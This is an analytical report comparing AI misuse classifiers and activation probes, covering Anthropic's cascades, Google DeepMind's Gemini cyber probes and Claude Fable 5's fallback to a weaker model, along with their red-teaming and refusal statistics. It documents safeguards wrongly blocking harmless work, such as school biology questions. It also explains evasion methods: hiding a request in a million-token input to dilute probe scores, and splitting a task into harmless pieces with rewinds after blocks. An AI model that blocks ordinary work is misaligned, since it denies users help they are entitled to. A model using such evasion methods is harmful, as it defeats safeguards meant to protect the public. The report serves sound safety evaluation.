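| System | Model guarded | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Added computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
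| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the system with the probe as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the old design's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance could account for the difference.

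To check this, suppose that the old design and the new one are equally vulnerable. Of the 893,000 queries to the two systems, 22.2% went to the new one, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The probability that at most one did is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

If the new system were no better than the old design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the new system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the old design's rate of 0.0187. The same test comparing the new system with the cascade without a probe gives a probability of about 0.5, so there is no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

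The evidence for judging the whole exchange is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. The one-sided probability of a difference that large by chance is about 0.045. This is only moderate evidence because the three systems were pooled after the results were known.

None of these calculations account for differences in difficulty between the campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, so some participants may not have bothered to report an attack that answered six questions.

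Anthropic also cites how long attackers took. They needed 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the system with the probe, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the minimum tends to be longer when there are fewer vulnerabilities, because the shortest of 13 times is usually shorter than a single time. The average for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours.

Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with the probe in about 1,700 hours of attempts. They had found four for the old design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They also found none for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The system with the probe received about a third as many queries as that cascade, so a determined expert might well break it too.

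The first generation's history is also a reason for caution. Sharma and colleagues had 183 active participants attack a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The participants submitted 113 reports, and none of their attacks got passing answers to all ten questions then in use. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for practical use. According to Anthropic's later summary, someone nevertheless found one universal jailbreak against the first generation in a bug bounty.

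One of the 113 reports looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software bug. The bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A defence that relies on stopping answers in time needs reliable surrounding software as well as accurate classifiers.

### Refusals in production

Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the first generation's 0.38% and reports a drop of 87%. The 0.38% was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using a version that covered only chemical weapons. The old design in the table, which covers all CBRN weapons, refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

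The refusal rate was 0.036% for the cascade without a probe and 0.050% for the cascade with one, an increase of 140 refusals per million requests. An alternative abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR website presents the cascade without a probe as the production system and treats probes as a further experiment. The probe may have caused the increase, but the two systems guarded different models at different times, and a different threshold would have changed either figure. The eightfold reduction in compute is much better established than any effect of the probe on refusals or robustness.

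Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure counts refusals across all production traffic, including any correct ones. Most of the 500 refusals per million requests are probably still false alarms, because serious CBRN requests must be rare.

The rate also looks low partly because most people never ask about anything close to these weapons. This makes it a poor comparison for the rates of SafeSwitch or CAST, which try to detect many more kinds of harm. Users who work in related sciences may see a much higher rate. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry, biology or nuclear physics and accounted for all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of those requests.

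## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini: long inputs, jailbreaks and false alarms

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Harmless requests that look suspicious are much more common on this subject than on the weapons that Anthropic's system covers.

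Harmful requests on this subject are hard to tell from harmless ones because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A request to find the weak points in some code might come from a thief or from the developer who has to fix them, and much ordinary programming uses the same vocabulary. In the researchers' data, a question about how to execute an SQL injection attack (a way of slipping commands into a database) counts as harmful, while one about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software counts as harmless.

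The probes score only what the user sends, including earlier turns of the conversation, whereas Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while the model writes its answer. If the score is above the threshold, the system can apply a "misuse mitigation" instead of letting the model continue. Kramár and colleagues don't specify the mitigation, so their results show how often the probes detect attacks, not how often Gemini refuses. Gemini may still refuse an attack that the probe misses.

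### How averaging hides a short attack

The probes use activations from the layer halfway through the model. The simplest one gives each token j a linear score and averages the scores over all n tokens:

f = (w · x_1 + w · x_2 + … + w · x_n) / n

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +8 each, every other token scores −1, and the system flags an input if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (50 × 8 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 3.5, so the system flags it. If the attacker puts the same request in a million-token prompt of otherwise harmless code, the average is (400 − 999,950) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.9996. That is almost the same as the −1 an input with no attack would score, so the system doesn't flag it.

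Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on long inputs. They made harmless ones by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, and made harmful ones in a similar way. The harmless inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens, a length Gemini accepts. The averaging probe missed 99% of the long harmful inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was to score each input by the highest value that a moving average of its token scores reaches. A probe scored this way missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of the long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security. A longer input gives random variation more chances to push the score over the threshold. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the probe would flag about 63% of harmless million-token inputs. Real token scores are not independent, but longer inputs still make false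 alarms more likely.

This result is only weak evidence about the probe that Anthropic now uses. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on plain averages at one layer and added the moving average afterwards, while Anthropic's later probe uses every layer and a loss designed for this kind of scoring.

### Attention, MultiMax and rolling means

An attention probe learns which tokens to count most. A small network first converts each activation x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe then has several "heads", each with two learned vectors, q and v. The product v · y_j measures how harmful a token looks to that head, and q · y_j determines its weight. The probe's score is the sum over its heads of

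Σ exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j), with both sums over all tokens j

Take a probe with one head, and suppose q · y_j is 5 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as a harmless one. In the 100-token prompt, the score rises from 3.5 to 7.9. In the million-token input, however, the harmful tokens still have only 0.7% of the total weight, and the score is −0.93. Attention copes with moderate dilution but not with this much, and the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too many long inputs, but in their main results this one flagged none of the harmless ones.)

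Attention probes are also cheap to run on long inputs, although it may look as if every new token requires recalculating all the weights. Each head can store its current average A and the total weight so far, then update them when a token with value v · y arrives:

new A = A + β(v · y − A)

Here β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight, including the new token's. The computation therefore grows linearly with input length, and the system does not need to store earlier activations.

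MultiMax, one of the researchers' own designs, removes the averaging. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token:

f = sum over heads of max_j (v · y_j)

In the one-head example, the score is 8 whether the input has 100 tokens or a million. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but a single odd token can now trigger it, and it flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

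m_t = Σ exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j), with j from t − 9 to t

f = max_t m_t

This formula is for one of the probe's ten heads. If all weights are equal, one stray token scoring +8 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.1. Ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +8, give 8, however long the rest of the input is. The rolling-means probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

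Another solution is to train on long inputs. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations of so many tokens do not fit in the chips' memory. The new designs get similar results from about 3,200 mostly short training prompts.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and found designs that, like MultiMax, take the highest score over the tokens. The best of these did about as well as rolling means. The search used some long inputs to compare designs, so the designs' results on long inputs are a less strict test of generalisation.

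Kramár and colleagues also ran the probes on public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, where the test data resembled the training data. On these tasks, the plain attention probe did at least as well as the new designs, including rolling means.

### How the threshold weighs false alarms against misses

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the error rates on validation data:

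weighted error = Σ w_i × error_i / Σ w_i

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

Suppose one threshold flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, and a lower threshold flags 0.7% and misses 9%. Their weighted totals are 50 × 0.3 + 5 × 12 = 75 and 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 9 = 80, so the rule selects the first, even though it misses a third more attacks. This makes sense if attacks are rare. Choosing a weight of 2 means accepting that people who work in security will get more false alarms than everyone else.

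An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table shows how much the weight matters for the rolling-means design.

| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
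| Long harmless inputs flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Automated red-teaming missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Whether the probe beats a language model also depends on the weights. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each input with instructions to classify it. With the old weights, the probe's weighted error was 0.9% and Flash's was 1.3%. With the new weights, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. Flash gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has no threshold to adjust when the weights change.

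### Errors on each kind of input

The next table compares the designs at the final weights. The first four rows show false alarms and the next five show missed attacks, so lower is better throughout.

| Test set | Average | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security prompts | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
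| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long harmless inputs | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
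| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

No method is best on every kind of input. The moving average catches the most multi-turn attacks and red-teaming prompts, but it would be unusable for anyone who discusses security with the model. The rolling means probe has the lowest weighted error of these probes because its worst failure is less severe than theirs.

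The probe's false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 0.7%, is still high for a public service. At that rate, it would flag 7,000 of every million harmless requests. Anthropic's full cascade, which covers a different subject, flagged 500 in a million. All the ordinary prompts in this test were about coding, so the rate on everyday chat may be lower.

The results for harmless security questions are imprecise because the test sets appear to be small. The percentages are consistent with sets of 149 prompts and 61 conversations, so the 11.5% for rolling means would be seven of the 61 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

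Multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The rolling-means probe missed about a quarter of them. Only 41 of the training prompts were multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. A ten-token window is also poorly suited to these attacks, because their purpose becomes clear only over the whole conversation.

The researchers deliberately introduced some of the difficulty by taking the harmless training prompts from one Google product and the validation and test prompts from another. They also set the threshold on non-coding prompts and tested it on coding prompts. Production traffic also differs from training data, which makes this test more realistic than one using prompts from the same collection.

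The weighted errors need some caution, because averaging the table's rows with the stated weights gives about 4.2% for rolling means and 3.1% for Flash, not the published 2.6% and 2.0%. Missed attacks seem to count for less in the published totals than the formula implies. Flash and rolling means have the two lowest errors in the table either way. Kramár and colleagues also write that a variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but their results give it an error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

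### Jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

To test the probes on existing jailbreaks, the researchers applied publicly known methods to the short attacks. The training data contained none of these jailbreaks. The rolling-means probe missed 2.4% of the resulting prompts, compared with 8.6% of the same requests without a jailbreak. This is better than one might expect, since Kirch and colleagues' probes did badly on unseen attack types in open models, though those probes had a different task.

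The disguise itself may make a prompt look suspicious to the probe, which would then also flag harmless requests in the same disguise. The researchers did not test such requests, so it is unclear how much of the 97.6% detection rate comes from detecting harmful intent. The set of jailbreaks was also static.

The automated red-teaming test is harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack to disguise it, and a judge model checked that the rewritten request still led to a harmful answer, so that harmless rewrites didn't count as successes. The rolling-means probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, about twice as many as Flash did.

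Kramár and colleagues call this "adaptive red teaming", but the final version uses a single rewrite per request. They first tried giving the attacking model feedback on its earlier attempts, but dropped this because ten rounds of it did no better than repeating the first attempt ten times. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26% in development. The test is partly adaptive, but it does not include human experts who spend days on one system, as Anthropic's bug bounties did.

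Even so, the researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that this may be impossible. Any activation-based monitor can make misuse harder and more expensive, but developers should assume that a determined attacker will sometimes get past it.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Flash misses fewer of the hardest attacks than the rolling-means probe, but running it on every request is expensive. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues combine them in a cascade with two thresholds:

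- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the input as harmless;
- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats it as an attack;
- if the score is in between, Flash decides.

In Google DeepMind's design, a probe score above the upper threshold is final. This saves computation but leaves the probe's most confident false alarms uncorrected. Anthropic's cascade has no such threshold.

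Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave the lowest weighted error. This was below the 2.0% that Flash achieved alone, because the probe is right on some of the inputs that Flash gets wrong. Sending more inputs to Flash increased the error. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage instead of Flash cost more and did not reduce the error further.

The researchers report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is large, but its exact size is unclear. If all inputs cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The fiftieth may refer to a cascade that sends fewer inputs to Flash, or the uncertain inputs may be shorter than average and so cheaper to check. An appendix also gives the share as about 3%, not 8%.

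The advantage in accuracy is much less certain, since the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. They also measure different things. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so the probe's error bar shows how much the result might change with another 100 training runs. Flash's error bar shows only the uncertainty from the limited number of test inputs. The best point on the cascade's curve was also chosen using the test results, which tends to make it look slightly better than it would on new data.

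By contrast, the improvement over the older probe designs is well supported. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the rolling-means probe beat both linear probes every time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. It beat AlphaEvolve's best design 51% of the time, so there is no evidence that either is better.

### What Google has disclosed about deployment

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which products use the probes, what threshold they set, what share of live traffic the probes flag or what happens to a flagged request. The production probes may also differ from those in the paper. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how many harmless requests the deployed system stops, although they can do so roughly for Claude.

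Google's safety reports help to explain why it wants such a defence. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed its early warning threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google kept its mitigations in place as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. The report's cybersecurity section doesn't describe the mitigations or give results from testing them.

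Google also restricted who could use Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026. It first gave access to trusted security partners in its Fairwind programme while it revised the model's guardrails, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access alongside safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Checking who the users are is a sensible addition in security, because an attacker and a defender can send identical prompts, which a probe would score the same.

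## Claude Fable 5: flagged requests passed to another model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 became available to the public, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When these safeguards flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of a refusal.

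### The two-stage screen

Anthropic (2026) describes the cyber safeguard in the models' system card, a report on their capabilities and testing. Like Constitutional Classifiers++, the safeguard uses a probe followed by a separate classifier.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it was most concerned about. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

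Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Anthropic describes the two stages for cyber misuse, and the biology safeguard may work differently. All the results below are for complete safeguards, so they don't show how much the probe contributes.

### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

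In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice naming the model that responded. The API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can then resend the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback.

Fallback makes a false alarm less costly, because the user still gets a useful answer. It also makes a correct flag less protective, because an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 is willing to give. Both effects matter for where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the harm that flagging it prevents if it is, and C the cost of flagging it if it is harmless. Flagging is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

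p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a refusal has C = 1 and B = 99, which gives a threshold of 1%. If the request goes to Opus instead, and its answer is 90% as useful to an honest user as Fable's, C falls to 0.1. If Opus also gives an attacker a third of the help that Fable would, B falls to 66. The threshold is then 0.1 / 66.1, or about 0.15%, so it makes sense to flag much less suspicious requests. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might accept far more false alarms with fallback than with refusals.

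Fallback also makes the usual over-refusal rate less informative. Anthropic tested Fable 5, with its classifiers and model switching active, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Without a system prompt, it refused 0.01% of them, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. But the refusal rate includes only requests that the model declined to engage with, so a false alarm that ends in an answer from Opus doesn't count as an error. Measuring how false alarms affect users therefore requires a fallback rate as well as a refusal rate.

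### Cyber scores with and without safeguards

Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It found that the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber evaluations, and concluded that Fable 5 performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on such tasks. The table therefore compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which shows what the underlying model can do without safeguards.

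| Evaluation | Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Average number of 16 steps completed towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

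The benefit of fallback depends heavily on the task. Passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 removes about nine-tenths of Fable 5's success at building Firefox exploits, but barely reduces its ability to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at that.

On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable did some of the work before the system intervened, though this may have been mostly preparation. Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress in a set of cyber evaluations where the system blocked flagged requests outright. None of these evaluations involved an attempt to get around the safeguards.

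Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security researcher, saw the same behaviour during authorised, multi-step exploitation work. He told Information Age that Fable passed every turn to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*).

### Red-teaming

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task to get the target model to do a set of short cyber tasks. It could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

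The 5% seems to measure how often the attacker got Fable itself to do the task. In the apps, Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests instead, and the same automated attacker succeeded with Opus on more than half of the tasks. The safeguards are therefore much better at keeping attackers from using Fable's additional capabilities than at preventing simple cyber misuse in general. Anthropic notes that many of the tasks were easy and had legitimate uses, such as encrypting files on a remote server.

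In outside testing, Fable resisted static attacks better than adaptive ones. One partner sent it single harmful requests about cyber attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. Red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single requests.

After about two more days, the institute's jailbreak sometimes got Fable to complete several steps of a malicious task, but did not reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute describes these results as interim and cautions against using the time the jailbreak took as a measure of robustness. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on whether answers to single requests count as a failure, because Anthropic was mainly concerned about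 long tasks.

A bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Most of the evidence comes from a public competition that tested Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with the same classifier and a probe trained on Opus's own activations. Participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours of work and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, both among the simpler ones.

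The private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. At the public competition's rate of two successes in 100,000, the expected number of successes in 2,000 submissions is 0.04, so the zero doesn't show whether Fable is harder to break. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind after a block, as a real attacker might.

Other testers, who mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got the model to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, and needed five days to adapt it to the final version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. ALICE couldn't complete any of the tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently. The evidence supports Anthropic's view that breaking the safeguards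 is very difficult but possible.

Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, within days of the launch, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned around 1 July, Fable had a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted the directive "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't cover new techniques.

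### How often harmless work triggers a fallback

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. A session can include many requests, so the share of requests flagged may be much lower than 5%. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, and 5% of sessions had a fallback, about 0.26% of requests would be flagged. Flags probably cluster in sessions about biology or security, which would make the share of requests flagged higher.

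The average also doesn't show which users get the fallbacks. At launch, Anthropic had Fable pass most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, because it wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet made the classifiers precise. As a result, many biologists who used Fable got most of their answers from Opus 4.8.

A small independent test suggests how broad the biology safeguard was. The test's developer, seconds0, in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU. Opus answered all 120. The safeguards on Fable blocked 43, distributed as follows:

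| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions asked about natural selection in giraffes, and another about how energy moves through a cell.

The test's simple method is a strength. Each question ran separately with identical instructions, and a script recorded either an answer or a usage-policy error, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal. But the first 15 questions aren't a random sample, and the test covers only one point in time, before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguard in August. The small numbers also limit comparisons between subjects. If the safeguards were equally likely to block biology and virology questions, a gap at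 least as large as 15 to 11 would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

All 15 high-school biology requests were blocked, which implies a true block rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to cover most of biology, so the classifier was probably working as intended, but the rule was too broad for students and teachers. The lack of blocks in computer security fits the training data for the cyber classifiers, which emphasised long tasks over factual questions.

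In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the test produced hard errors instead of fallbacks to another model, and seconds0 warns that one such error could halt a larger automated job. For those users, a false alarm was at least as bad as an ordinary refusal.

Programming work triggered fallbacks more often than the session average. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied's company blog (2026), which cites the system card. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 percentage points lower on that benchmark than the equivalent Mythos model because of the cyber safeguards.

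In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends passing flagged requests to Opus. Anthropic would not have released Mythos 5 to everyone without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using Opus 5% of the time is using it all the time. This argument is good for a user whose work rarely triggers the classifiers, but much weaker for a biologist, who would have paid twice the price of Opus for a model that usually passed the question to Opus anyway.

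### Narrower rules since July

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards several times. Opus 5, released on 24 July, is not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe on every Opus 5 request, followed by a second stage, with flagged cyber exchanges going to Opus 4.8. The main change is that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The same search is still blocked in compiled programs, where the human-readable code is missing and the work is more often offensive.

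Anthropic claims that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, gives a similar comparison from one benchmark, FrontierBench, where the rate fell from 42% to 5%, an 88% reduction. These figures are second-hand, and the commentary doesn't specify whether they count calls, attempts or whole tasks. Neither comparison shows how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from the narrower rule. Allowing searches of source code would reduce flags even if the classifiers were no more accurate.

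In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This change is separate from the 85% reduction on Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does.

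The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. In early testing, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

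Fable 5.2 also passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Keeping the older model for cybersecurity makes sense if the aim is to limit what an attacker gains, since Opus 5 is generally stronger at cyber tasks. But as Fable improves, the gap between its answers and the fallback model's widens, so people whose harmless security requests are flagged lose more in answer quality.

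According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, after the safeguards had switched to it.

### Access for verified professionals

Defenders and attackers can send identical requests, so Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos through separate verification programmes.

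The cyber programme used to have a single level of access. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced it with three:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
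- **Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

All three include Mythos models and adjust the safeguards to match the permitted work. Individuals have to show government identification, and organisations have to meet security requirements such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic also requires data retention to monitor for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can opt out of retention for internal work. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone.

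Verified users have fewer legitimate requests blocked by mistake, but they first have to complete paperwork and wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must supply client references or test reports and show that at least two of its testers hold security certifications. Anthropic warns approved users that the classifiers may still block some of the work their tier allows.
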